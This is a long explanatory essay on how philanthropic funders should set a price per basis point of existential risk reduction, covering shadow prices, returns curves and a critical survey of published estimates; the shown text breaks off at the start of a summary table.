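If both money and people are scarce, each has its own shadow price, and a project has to do at least as much good as the money and people it uses could do elsewhere. The donation adviser gives the example of political donations. Some have a legal cap per person, so donors are scarce, and a donor's first $50,000 or so each year does substantially more good than anything they give beyond that.

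### When the value matters again

The value of a basis point dropped out of the derivation because the funder could buy only basis points. Once the funder has a second aim, it has to compare basis points with something else, so their value enters the derivation again.

Suppose a funder with $4.4 billion also supports global health, where each dollar does $20 of good however much it spends. In the same units, the $1 billion risk project does $50 of good per dollar and the $3 billion project about $17. The funder should therefore pay for the three cheapest risk projects and spend the remaining $3 billion on health. If a basis point were worth $10 billion, the $3 billion project would do $33 of good per dollar and should get the money instead. The two uses are equally good when a basis point is worth $6 billion. Within this range, the funder has to decide how much it cares about future people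 before it can divide its money. With only $400 million, it could postpone that decision, since the two risk projects it could pay for would do more good per dollar than health as long as a basis point is worth more than $600 million.

In such a case, the most a funder should pay for a basis point is its value divided by the value a dollar produces elsewhere, here $5 billion / 20 = $250 million. For Sempere, someone choosing between global health and existential risk should ask what price per basis point would make them equally good, while someone choosing among existential risk projects should ask what the best one costs per basis point. Sempere thinks people who used the first price for the second decision have overvalued many projects.

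The value also matters when the budget stops binding. The derivation treated unspent money as useless, but a dollar that the funder keeps can still do at least a dollar's worth of good, if only by going back to someone who will spend it on themselves. The funder should therefore choose how much to spend, s, to maximise

v × R(s) + (B − s)

A funder with enough money should stop spending when v × R'(s) has fallen to 1. At that point the marginal cost of a basis point, 1/R'(s), equals v. Any further reduction in risk would cost more than it is worth, however large the budget.

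Suppose the example had a sixth project costing $30 billion and a seventh costing $100 billion, each of which also removes 10 basis points. The sixth costs $3 billion per basis point, so a funder that can afford it should buy it. The seventh costs $10 billion per basis point, twice what a basis point is worth, so nobody should buy it. A funder with $200 billion should spend $44.4 billion on the first six projects and find another use for the rest. Its bar is now $5 billion, which is what a basis point is worth, and another hundred billion dollars wouldn't raise it.

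Similarly, Sempere notes that his $5 million price would no longer be valid if funders could reduce the risk to zero and still have money left.

### The funder and the planner

Zhang and another participant argued over these two cases in 2021, at first without realising that they had different buyers in mind. Zhang had seen Open Philanthropy's $20 billion price and couldn't reconcile it with how much more cheaply the movement seemed able to reduce risk. The other participant answered that the total one would be willing to pay is different from what the next dollar achieves, and that people usually pay only a small part of what a thing is worth to them, as with transport or health care.

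Zhang replied with the textbook rule that people keep buying until the last unit costs as much as it is worth, so a movement that valued the world at $200 trillion should keep spending until a basis point costs $20 billion. The other participant pointed out that the movement had perhaps $50 billion, and that deciding how to spend it isn't the same as allocating the whole world's resources as a central planner. Zhang had meant the movement's own money, and agreed that imagining being the planner made little sense.

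A movement with $50 billion could buy two and a half basis points at $20 billion each, or up to 500 if they are available at $100 million each. It should pay $20 billion for one only after it has bought all the cheaper ones, and on almost any view of the available projects, it would run out of money before then.

Zhang's rule is nevertheless correct for a buyer whose money doesn't run out. The planner can always spend more on safety by leaving people less to consume, so a dollar of safety spending costs a dollar of consumption. That makes the shadow price 1, and the bar, which is the value divided by the shadow price, equals the value. Jones's model has this form, and so does the test that Shulman and Thornley apply to their package of projects. A government that can raise taxes should buy that package at $40 billion per basis point, because the benefit is larger. A foundation with a bar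 of $30 million should refuse it, because the price is more than a thousand times too high. (Taxes do some harm of their own, so a government's shadow price is probably somewhat above 1.)

The other participant was right that a funder's price has to depend on its wealth, and added that a foundation's best plan might be to spend 3% to 5% of its money each year, an amount that wouldn't change if one added the value of the entire galaxy to that of the Earth. This is the cancelling of v put into words, and it holds only for a funder with a single aim. The movement also pays for malaria nets, so a more valuable future is a reason for it to move money from nets to existential risk.

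The remark about transport and health care is weaker, because a buyer can pay much less than a good is worth on average and still pay full value for the last unit. Someone who would have paid $100 for the first bus ride of the month may take a final one that is barely worth the fare. A foundation's budget keeps it from buying basis points until the last one is barely worth its price.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, Zhang took the opposite side when a reader proposed paying for a project up to the value of the lives it would save. Zhang objected that a project's cost is not the same as its value, and that the movement had nowhere near that much money. The reader then stated the full rule, which is that a funder should pay for any project that costs no more than it is worth, but if the budget can't cover all of those projects, should divide the money to do the most good.

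A foundation and a government can therefore disagree about a project without either making a mistake. A foundation with $400 million should put nothing into the $10 billion project, but it could reasonably spend $20 million on a campaign with a one in ten chance of persuading a government to pay for the project. The campaign would remove one basis point in expectation for $20 million of the foundation's money, which is below its bar of $30 million per basis point. The government, if persuaded, would be buying something worth five times its cost.

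## How fast does the accepted price rise as the budget grows?

In the five-project example, the bar rose almost as fast as the budget because each project removed 10 basis points of risk but cost about three times as much as the one before it. If all five had cost $100 million, the bar would have been $10 million per basis point at any budget up to $500 million.

How fast the price rises therefore depends on the shape of the returns curve R(B). No funder has a complete list of projects to draw this curve from, so anyone predicting the bar at a different budget has to assume a shape, and two shapes are common.

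### Logarithmic returns

The logarithmic curve is

R(B) = k × ln(1 + B/b)

where ln is the natural logarithm, k is a number of basis points and b is a sum of money. Its slope is k / (b + B), so the marginal price of a basis point is

(b + B) / k

The price is b/k for the first dollar spent and has doubled by the time the funder has spent b. Once the budget is much larger than b, doubling the budget roughly doubles the price.

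Take b = $1 billion and k = 20 basis points, both chosen only for illustration:

| Budget | Basis points removed | Average price | Marginal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 13.9 | $72 million | $100 million |
| $4 billion | 32.2 | $124 million | $250 million |
| $19 billion | 59.9 | $317 million | $1 billion |
| $99 billion | 92.1 | $1.07 billion | $5 billion |

If a basis point is worth $5 billion, the budget stops binding at $99 billion.

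The gap between the two prices widens as the budget grows. The marginal price is 1.4 times the average at a budget of $1 billion and more than three times the average at $19 billion. At the larger budget, a donor with a limit of $500 million who relied on the average would pay twice that limit.

### Constant elasticity

On the other common curve, the marginal price is proportional to B^η. The exponent η (eta) is an elasticity, so a 1% larger budget raises the price by about η percent. Doubling the budget multiplies the price by 2^η, which leaves it unchanged at η = 0, raises it 41% at η = 0.5, and doubles it at η = 1, as eventually happens on the logarithmic curve. For any η below 1, the average price is (1 − η) times the marginal price at every budget.

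If every curve starts from $100 million per basis point at a budget of $1 billion, the marginal prices are:

| Budget | η = 0.375 | η = 0.5 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $4 billion | $168 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| $19 billion | $302 million | $436 million | $1 billion |
| $99 billion | $560 million | $995 million | $5 billion |

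With η = 0.5, the price wouldn't reach $5 billion until the funder had spent $2.5 trillion. With η = 0.375, it would take about $34 trillion, by which time the funder would have removed nearly 10,900 basis points of risk. That is impossible, because certain extinction is only 10,000 basis points. A flat curve can describe returns over some range of budgets, but it has to steepen eventually.

### Projects too large for the bar

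The bar is a reliable test only for projects that are small relative to the budget. Suppose a funder with $4 billion faces the logarithmic curve above, so its bar is $250 million per basis point. A proposed $3 billion project would remove 15 basis points of risk but achieve nothing unless fully funded. It costs $200 million per basis point, which is under the bar.

The funder should still refuse. Paying for the project would leave $1 billion for everything else, which would remove 13.9 basis points of risk instead of the 32.2 that $4 billion would have removed. The funder would give up about 18 basis points of risk reduction to gain 15.

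The bar is misleading here because the displaced work costs $250 million per basis point only for the first dollars taken away, and $100 million for the last. The average is $164 million per basis point, so the project has to beat that price. The difference hardly matters for a $300 million project, which would displace 1.24 basis points, compared with the 1.20 calculated from the bar.

If the funder can buy any fraction of the $3 billion project, it should spend $1 billion on it, for a net gain of about half a basis point. If it has to buy the whole project, the purchase is worthwhile only once the budget passes about $4.7 billion. With a $19 billion budget, the project displaces just over 3 basis points and is well worth buying.

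Open Philanthropy uses a similar calculation for its own budget. The loss from misallocating money is roughly the amount misallocated times half the resulting gap in marginal cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2022 that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would do only about as much harm as wasting $5 million. Doubling the misallocated amount also doubles the gap, so it roughly quadruples the loss. A small error in a funder's bar therefore does little harm, but the funder should compare a project that would take most of its budget with everything the project would displace.

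Projects of this size exist in other fields. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, lists $10 billion to $12 billion of possible advance commitments in health, climate and other areas. An advance commitment is a promise to pay for a new product if someone develops it. The funder pays nothing if nobody does, but has to keep the money available in the meantime. One of the listed commitments would offer about $700 million for a vaccine that cuts methane from livestock.

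### Why research might have logarithmic returns

The argument for the logarithmic curve comes largely from Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) and its companion essays, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They concern fields, such as research or lobbying, that consist of many one-off problems.

Cotton-Barratt begins with a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it might take anywhere between x and y dollars to solve, with every doubling in that range equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The chance of success by the time the field has spent z is then

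ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is $10 million and y is $10 billion, each doubling adds 10 percentage points. Going from $100 million to $200 million helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so a dollar does a tenth as much good at the higher level of spending.

This is the forecast before work starts. If the field has spent $1 billion without success, the easier possibilities are ruled out, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises to 30%. That figure assumes the problem would take at most $10 billion to solve. With no upper limit, and the same ignorance about the scale of the problem at every stage, the chance per doubling stays constant.

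Cotton-Barratt then considers a field with many problems, assuming that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no solution is worth far more than the others. Solving the problems that cost around $100 million each will take ten times as much money in total as solving those that cost around $10 million, and will do about the same amount of good. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds a similar benefit, much as in the five-project example.

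The result doesn't depend much on how well the field chooses its problems. It roughly holds whether funders pick the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost or know only which problems are easiest. If they know nothing and spread money evenly over all the open problems, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, spending five times as much cut the marginal return to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

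Some evidence from science is consistent with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while spending on drug research grew exponentially, and that in 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found a similar pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Drug approvals may have stagnated for other reasons as well.

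The curve fits worst at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number. It found logarithmic returns in mature fields but returns closer to a square root (η = 0.5) in young ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors measures progress well.

Knowledge about a particular problem can also justify departing from the general pattern. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay that relies on logarithmic returns, gives the example of COVID vaccines. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could deliver a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.

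### Why bednets might be different

Open Philanthropy has assumed a much flatter curve for GiveWell's recommendations, which mostly fund delivering cheap health goods such as bednets and vitamin A. In 2021 it used η = 0.375, which means that doubling the money would raise the price of a given benefit by 30%. It fitted this number to GiveWell's projections of what GiveWell could fund, but GiveWell had little confidence in those projections.

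*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains the contrast with two hypothetical charities that each receive $10 million and then another $10 million. The first distributes bednets and can take its second $10 million to a new district with slightly less malaria, so its cost-effectiveness falls only from 1,100x to 1,000x. At Open Philanthropy's value of $100,000 for a healthy year, the price of a healthy year rises from $91 to $100. The second researches malaria treatments and may not find enough specialists to hire, so its cost-effectiveness falls from 2,000x to 500x, and the price rises from $50 to $200.

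These numbers are invented, and Open Philanthropy has less evidence for research than for bednets. In 2023, Berger and Oehlsen called logarithmic returns to research and advocacy a prior, an assumption made before looking at the particular case.

Another reason they give is that other donors already cover most of GiveWell's best opportunities, so Open Philanthropy's money goes to a flatter part of the curve. In the logarithmic example, a funder working alone raises the price from $100 million to $250 million by expanding from $1 billion to $4 billion. If other donors have already spent $15 billion, the same expansion raises it only from $850 million to $1 billion.

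Most current work on existential risk is research, policy and advocacy, which suggests an η closer to 1 than to 0.375. This could change at much larger budgets, because a funder could start to buy physical things such as protective equipment. Suppose such equipment removed risk at a steady $500 million per basis point. On the logarithmic curve above, the funder would start buying it at a budget of $9 billion, and the bar would then stay at $500 million until the funder had bought all the useful equipment.

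### How little anyone knows about the curve for existential risk

None of this evidence comes from work on existential risk. Cotton-Barratt can estimate the returns to medical research from a trend. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. A similar estimate for extinction would need a record of how far the risk fell each year as spending grew. Nobody has one, so any values for k, b and η are guesses based on the guesses about individual projects.

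The respondent to Zhang's question who put the bar at $154 million relied on a single judgement, that the last $2 billion of the movement's $50 billion removes 13 basis points of risk. Its implications depend on the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic curve with b = $1 billion, the whole $50 billion removes about 13 percentage points, and the bar would be about $18 million if only $5 billion were left. With η = 0.5, the $50 billion removes about 6 percentage points, and the bar at $5 billion would be about $49 million. To compare the curves, a funder can at least ask which total it finds more believable.

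The assumption that no single solution dwarfs the others is also doubtful here. If one technical advance would remove most of the risk from AI, the returns to the field as a whole would come mostly in one jump, even though the model of a single problem still gives a logarithmic forecast.

For a young field that is mainly research, an η between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable guess. A tenfold increase in the budget would then multiply the accepted price by about three to ten.

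### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Both curves describe what different budgets would buy from the same set of projects, people and organisations. If researchers find new projects, or more people train for the work, the price at any given budget falls.

In the logarithmic example, suppose the supply of good projects grows by half, so that k rises from 20 to 30. With a $4 billion budget, the price falls from $250 million to $167 million. If the budget doubles to $8 billion at the same time, the price rises to $300 million instead of $450 million. The supply would have to grow by 80% to keep the price at $250 million with the doubled budget.

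Open Philanthropy has seen such shifts. In late 2021 it expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of grants for 2022 that were at least 8 times as good as giving cash. By July 2022, Berger and Favaloro expected at least $600 million. With η = 0.375, an increase of that size lowers the price at any given budget by about 12%. Berger and Oehlsen likewise say that Open Philanthropy's bar became stricter in 2023 partly because of new programmes, such as one on air quality in South Asia.

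A funder can pay for a shift directly. One grant in the 2022 update gave the charity Evidence Action $14 million to look for promising health programmes that nobody was running yet. GiveWell expected this to open up about $40 million a year of good new grants by 2025.

The accepted price rises faster with the budget when a funder has to spend the money within a year than when it can spread the spending over a decade. Open Philanthropy thought that quadrupling its spending in a single year would require making grants that were much less cost-effective, while quadrupling it over ten years might not, since there would be time to prepare. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) reports that GiveWell held back about $110 million in 2021, a fifth of what it expected to raise, because the grants available immediately were much worse than those it expected to find over the next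 few years.

GiveWell's experience in 2026 also suggests a steep curve in the short run. With η = 0.375, lowering its threshold from 8 to 6 times the benchmark should more than double the amount it can grant, which for an organisation of its size would mean several hundred million dollars more a year. GiveWell expects the change to add around $90 million this year. (It made the change partway through the year, so the effect over a full year could be larger.)

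### When money isn't the limit

Donors may soon test how steep these curves are. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the listing price. Rough projections put new giving from AI wealth at $37 billion to $40 billion a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Only part of the new money would go to existential risk, and pledged shares can lose value. Even so, the Center for Global Development thinks the organisations that advise such donors might have to grow five- or ten-fold.

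Coefficient Giving's staff already describe a shortage of grantmakers and founders. In May 2026, the organisation expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. One of its grantmakers, lukeprog (2026), estimates in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The team had stopped inviting one kind of application to spend the time finding founders for organisations that didn't yet exist, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

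More grantmakers might also bring in more money. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) argues that donors give more readily when someone can find and check projects for them. But new grantmakers are hard to train quickly, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) says there is no well-developed pipeline for them.

Several readers of lukeprog's post were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund, SFF, hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and that there are 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Abramovitch thought this was plenty of grantmakers, and that some of them might do more good by working on safety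 themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the number of people who could work on safety if funded matters more than the number who already do.

Alexander's objection is strong if grantmakers' time is scarcer than money. Suppose a $10 million top-up for an existing organisation takes a week of staff time and removes 0.05 basis points of existential risk, while starting a new organisation with $10 million takes twelve weeks and removes 0.2. The new organisation is cheaper, at $50 million per basis point against $200 million. But in those twelve weeks staff could make twelve top-ups, which would remove 0.6 basis points, three times as much, for $120 million. A funder with more money than its staff have time to grant should make the top-ups, even though they cost four times as much per basis point.

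Part of lukeprog's answer was that some organisations could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Holding money back makes sense only if it has a better use later or elsewhere, in which case money is still scarce. A missing grantmaker then delays $30 million of grants, but the money isn't lost. The harm from the delay depends on how soon the danger might arrive.

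A very neglected field may have no organisations to fund. A commenter on the essay about tractability considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but gave up after finding no organisations working on it. In AI safety, funders are trying to create new organisations to fill the gap. According to *Open Thread 451* (2026), on Alexander's blog, Coefficient Giving now offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is starting an institute that hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians on AI safety by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September.

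Until such efforts produce results, more money may achieve little, and in politics it may do harm. Leicht warns in *The Flood* (2026) that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington are ready to receive large sums, and that pouring money into them too visibly would unite their opponents and could make candidates avoid the subject. Neither curve accounts for this, because on both, every extra dollar removes at least a little risk.

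## What do the published prices per basis point measure, and what can each be used for?

Published prices for a basis point of existential risk range from a few million dollars or less to far more than all the money in the world. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* separates three things that such a price can mean:

- what the lives saved are worth, at $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each year of life
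- the price at which reducing existential risk saves lives as cheaply as the best global health charities do, at about $5,000 a life
- the price of the cheapest basis point that a funder's next dollar can still buy

If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, reducing existential risk by one basis point saves years of life worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. On the same assumptions, a donor who wants to match the cost-effectiveness of the health charities should pay up to $4 billion for that reduction. The price of the next available basis point doesn't depend on population size, and most people who estimated it in answer to Zhang's 2021 question put it between $25 million and $1 billion.

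Some published figures only estimate what a particular project would cost, but readers have mistaken them for both values and bars.

### Bars from 2021

Zhang's own answer varied with the price per basis point. Zhang was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million if the estimate of their effect was robust, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding a project but supported research and small early grants. Far above $10 billion, Zhang opposed funding a project and mostly opposed researching it.

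Zhang based the $100 million on a single project, which Zhang declined to name. People in the movement had thought it not worth funding a few years earlier and now thought it was, although nobody had learned much new about it. Zhang calculated a price per basis point from the project's price, then raised it twice, because Zhang was probably too optimistic about how much risk the project would remove and because the movement was likely to have more money than the project's price implied.

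A friend of Zhang's got a slightly lower figure by a different method, dividing the movement's total money by the total remaining risk and then adjusting for the difference between average and marginal projects. Zhang didn't report the friend's inputs, but dividing the $50 billion that people then attributed to the movement by Ord's 1,667 basis points gives $30 million per basis point. If marginal projects cost about three times the average, the bar would be about $90 million per basis point.

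Spencer Ericson, a researcher at the charity adviser SoGive, later collected the answers in *Thresholds 1: What Does Good Look Like for Longtermism?* They include Simon Skade's $154 million, from the guess about what the movement's last $2 billion achieves, and Oliver Habryka's gut estimate of about $1 billion. Habryka thought the projects then being funded definitely cost less than this per basis point, but he saw little hope of expanding them much without making them worse. He also thought the movement lacked other things more than it lacked money.

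William Kiely estimated a price of $34 million to $340 million per basis point, using what Kiely called the wrong method. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, had guessed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports small projects on existential risk, were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants to global health. The health grants saved a life for about $4,250. At a tenth to a hundredth of that price, saving the 800,000 lives in a basis point would cost $34 million to $340 million. The calculation only converts Todd's guess into a price per basis point, and it counts only present lives. If Todd was also counting future generations, the fund's grants save fewer present lives per dollar than Kiely assumed, and the price per basis point is higher.

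### The reversal test

Zach Stein-Perlman first estimated that $50 million of well-directed money could probably reduce existential risk by one basis point, or $100 million allowing for less well-directed grants. Stein-Perlman then considered whether removing $100 million from the field in exchange for a one-basis-point reduction would be a good trade, and firmly concluded that it would not. Stein-Perlman settled on $25 million of well-directed money, or $50 million of typical spending, and suggested that others check their figures in the same way.

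The check works because people tend to hear "how much would buy a basis point?" as "how much would surely be enough?" Suppose a funder's last $100 million removes two basis points of risk. The funder can truthfully say that $100 million buys a basis point, since it buys two, but it would lose by giving up $100 million for only one. Its bar is $50 million, the only price at which it is indifferent both to trading money for a basis point and to trading a basis point for money.

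The result depends on which money one imagines removing. Stein-Perlman noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million ever, which makes $100 million sound like a huge loss. Zhang replied that taking money from Open Philanthropy's reserves felt much better than taking it from organisations already at work. The bar concerns the money a funder would spend last, so the test should remove that money rather than the salaries of the field's best research group. Most people also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which could push the answer too low. A cautious user might treat the two answers as a range.

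### How one guess became many

In September 2022, Zhang added a warning to the original question that the figures of $100 million to $1 billion were off the cuff and not at all robust. Zhang didn't think them crazy, partly because other people had independently reached similar ones, but worried that a large secondary literature or large decisions would come to depend on them. That could produce an information cascade, in which people copy a number from one another and then take their agreement as evidence for it. By then Zhang saw more reasons to think the true cost of reducing risk was above the estimates than below them. But Zhang also thought that overspending on marginal projects does more harm than underspending, which is a reason to keep the bar strict.

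People used the numbers anyway. Sempere mentions a private document in which Thomas Kwa priced everything in the movement by working back from Zhang's estimate. Ericson quoted Zhang's warning in full, then proposed the median of the collected answers, £750 million (about $1 billion) per basis point, as a tentative standard for the charities that SoGive recommends.

That median mixes answers to different questions. The collection included valuations by Sempere of $99 billion and more, which raise the median but don't measure what a limited budget can buy. The five answers about the movement's own money were roughly $50 million, $100 million, $100 million, $154 million and $1 billion. Their median is $100 million, a tenth of the proposed standard.

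Ericson noticed that nearly all the answers were lower than SoGive's figures, which started at £4 billion and came from multiplying the number of lives by £5,000. Ericson suggested that the commenters had probably lowered their figures to account for uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that they were estimating a funding bar, while SoGive had calculated the price at which reducing existential risk breaks even with global health. One reader asked why SoGive needed a threshold when a donor could fund the most cost-effective projects first until the money ran out. Ericson answered that a threshold tells donors when to hold money back for better projects later. That is a good use for a threshold, but it requires a forecast of later projects, which a poll about current ones doesn't provide.

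Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, used the median of a similar collection, equivalent to about $460 million per basis point, as the amount of risk that a dollar removes. That is reasonable only if the people who supplied the bars knew what marginal projects achieve. (Grilo's main argument is that preventing extinction soon may hardly raise the chance of an astronomically large future, and it doesn't depend on this number.)

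Sempere also warns that when funders adopt each other's funding bars, they may all reject a project that none of them has looked at closely, because each assumes the others had good reasons to turn it down.

### What particular projects cost

The $20 billion figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. She gave it as $200 trillion per world saved in an early 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra was trying to estimate the value of Open Philanthropy's last dollar, the least effective one it would ever spend. A funder that knows this value should make every grant that does better and save the rest of its money.

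Open Philanthropy already had a lower limit for global health, because GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, could absorb the whole fortune with roughly constant returns. Cotra wanted an equivalent for the long-term future and looked for it in biosecurity, because biological research is expensive and the field is large. She considered a package of vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, rapid sequencing at outbreak sites, and faster drug design. It might shorten the wait for a vaccine or antiviral against a new pathogen from several months or a year to a few weeks.

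Cotra assumed that civilisation would reach this ability eventually, and that the money would bring it forward by several months to a year. The benefit was a share of the existential risk from biology during that time. To see the scale, suppose that this risk is three basis points a year and that having the technology a year early removes a tenth of it. The package then removes 0.3 basis points, and at Cotra's price it would cost $6 billion. (These inputs are only illustrative.)

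The $20 billion is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what one very large project would cost. Cotra expected grants on AI risk to do better and expected Open Philanthropy to spread its money over several areas. She wanted to check that the organisation could still do some good if it gave its entire fortune to the long-term future. The estimate didn't change Open Philanthropy's spending at the time, because it had trouble finding enough good grants to make.

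Sempere reads the same figure as a threshold for beating global health, but whether a project at that price does so depends on the funder's values. At $20 billion for 800,000 present lives, each life costs $25,000, five times the price at the best health charities. The project is the better choice only for someone who thinks a basis point is worth at least five times the present lives it saves.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* cites an estimate that implies an even higher price: $250 billion to reduce the existential risk from biology by 1%. That reduction is relative, so with Ord's 3% as the starting risk, it comes to three basis points at $83 billion each, or about $104,000 per present life. The post adopts $1,000 per life as a rough best guess, equivalent to $800 million per basis point, because the original estimate was conservative and the same work would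 prevent smaller pandemics. The first reason justifies some reduction in the price, but doesn't establish that the reduction should be a factor of a hundred. The second is a benefit other than reducing existential risk, so it shouldn't affect the price per basis point.

Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick investigation from autumn 2022, uses a project's cost and a bar together as intended. The project, a series of trials of foods that people could still produce in a nuclear winter, such as seaweed and leaf protein, would cost $10 million to $100 million. *Speedrun* put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 18 basis points. It gave the trials a 15% to 60% chance of leading to good emergency plans, and estimated that such plans would remove 5% to 30% of the risk.

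The estimate was $260 million per basis point, with a 70% chance that the true figure lay between $2.2 million and $2.7 billion. Rethink Priorities had a median bar of $500 million and a strict bar of $100 million at the time, so the project passed the first and failed the second. That result could easily have been different. The model gave a different answer each time it ran, and $260 million was the median of 11 runs. Multiplying the middles of the listed ranges by hand gives about $47 million, which would have passed both bars.

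Rethink Priorities concluded that somebody should probably do the project, but that it shouldn't do so itself, because organisations with more expertise were already working on the problem and an affordable, highly protective suit or mask for pandemics looked about ten times as cost-effective. Funders can therefore use a cost-effectiveness bar to rule out projects, but not to decide who should carry out the ones that pass.

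### Sempere's floor, benchmark and ceiling

Sempere published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* in July 2026, but SoGive had commissioned it some years earlier, and its inputs date from then. The paper puts the money available for reducing existential risk at $3 billion to $15 billion, and bases its estimate of the size of the AI safety field partly on a 2022 count. Anyone using the results now should replace both estimates.

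The lowest of its three thresholds is about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. It is the field's money divided by a total risk of 7% to 30%. Used as a bar, it would be right only if every basis point cost the same and the money could eliminate the whole risk. As a floor for the bar, it needs much weaker assumptions. Let B be the field's budget, T the total risk in basis points and R(B) the reduction that the budget buys. The field can't remove more risk than there is, so R(B) is at most T. With diminishing returns, the marginal price is also at least as high as the average. Therefore

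bar = 1/R'(B) ≥ B/R(B) ≥ B/T

A funder should be eager to buy basis points at $5.4 million each, as Sempere recommends, because its maximum price should be at least that high if the inputs are right. But a funder that refused to pay more would spend nothing if the cheapest projects cost $20 million per basis point.

For the middle threshold, Sempere wanted a type of work that could absorb money steadily, so that a donor could always choose it over a worse proposal. The Long-Term Future Fund seemed unsuitable because its returns fall quickly as it grows and vary greatly from year to year. Sempere chose technical research on AI safety, of the kind done by students in the training programme MATS, and estimated its price from the whole field's record:

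- the field has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points
- it has 300 to 10,000 people
- each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year and has worked for 3 to 7 years so far

The median result is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times as high. The mean is so much higher because the calculation divides by an uncertain number that may be close to zero. Suppose that $100 million removes either ten basis points or one ten-thousandth of a basis point, with equal probability. The price per basis point is $10 million in the first case and $1 trillion in the second, so the mean price is about $500 billion. But the $100 million removes about five basis points on average, which works out to about $20 million per basis point.

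A funder that wants to remove as much risk as possible should average the basis points per dollar before converting to a price. Sempere's results give an average of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million per basis point. The median price is too high for this purpose because it gives no extra weight to the possibility that the research has been extremely effective.

Even the $7.4 million figure is an average over everything the field has done, and the next researcher may achieve less. The figure also leaves out possible harm. Sempere notes that people close to AI safety helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that drawing attention to powerful AI may have encouraged less careful companies to build it. SoGive's editors suspected that the field had removed more risk than Sempere assumed, and had done so with fewer people and shorter careers but at a higher cost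 per person. Together, those changes would probably lower the price per basis point.

The highest threshold, about $3 billion, is based on the largest effort that humanity could plausibly organise against a danger such as AI or a pandemic. It would employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year. Multiplying the middle values gives about $32 trillion. Sempere assumes the effort would lower the risk from 100% to zero, so each of the 10,000 basis points costs $3.2 billion.

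The result depends on assuming that catastrophe was otherwise certain. If the same effort eliminated a risk of one in six, it would cost $19 billion per basis point. The figure is also an average, and the last basis points would cost more than the first. Sempere accepts that the figure doesn't strictly limit what a small donor might pay, but treats exceeding it as a warning sign. A proposal that costs more per basis point would be too expensive to solve the problem even if the whole world joined in. The figure is therefore a sensible test for rejecting proposals to private donors early, but it would be a poor limit for a government.

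### Estimates from 2026

Recent estimates often use microdooms, or hundredths of a basis point. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected effect of their donations. For work on catastrophic risks, the site divides each donation by a "cost per microprobability". The default for AI risk is about $1.2 million, or $120 million per basis point.

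This is very close to Zhang's $100 million, but it only weakly confirms that figure. Language models produced most of the site's estimates by combining existing research, much of it from the movement in which Zhang's figure circulated. The estimates also don't distinguish between average and marginal effects, so the first donor to a neglected field and the latest donor to a crowded one would appear to achieve the same reduction per dollar.

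*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) shows how an error can enter such a model. The article, published in April, attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Hazem added a correction in May, after a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. The article had also cited a forecast that doesn't exist. Hazem suspects that the mistake came from using a language model to find sources, and now endorses the article only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. If the benefit of a career is proportional to the size of the risk, correcting 0.75% to 25% multiplies the estimated benefit by 33.

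### Matching the figure to the decision

The table groups the main figures by question.

| Question | Price per basis point | Who and when | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
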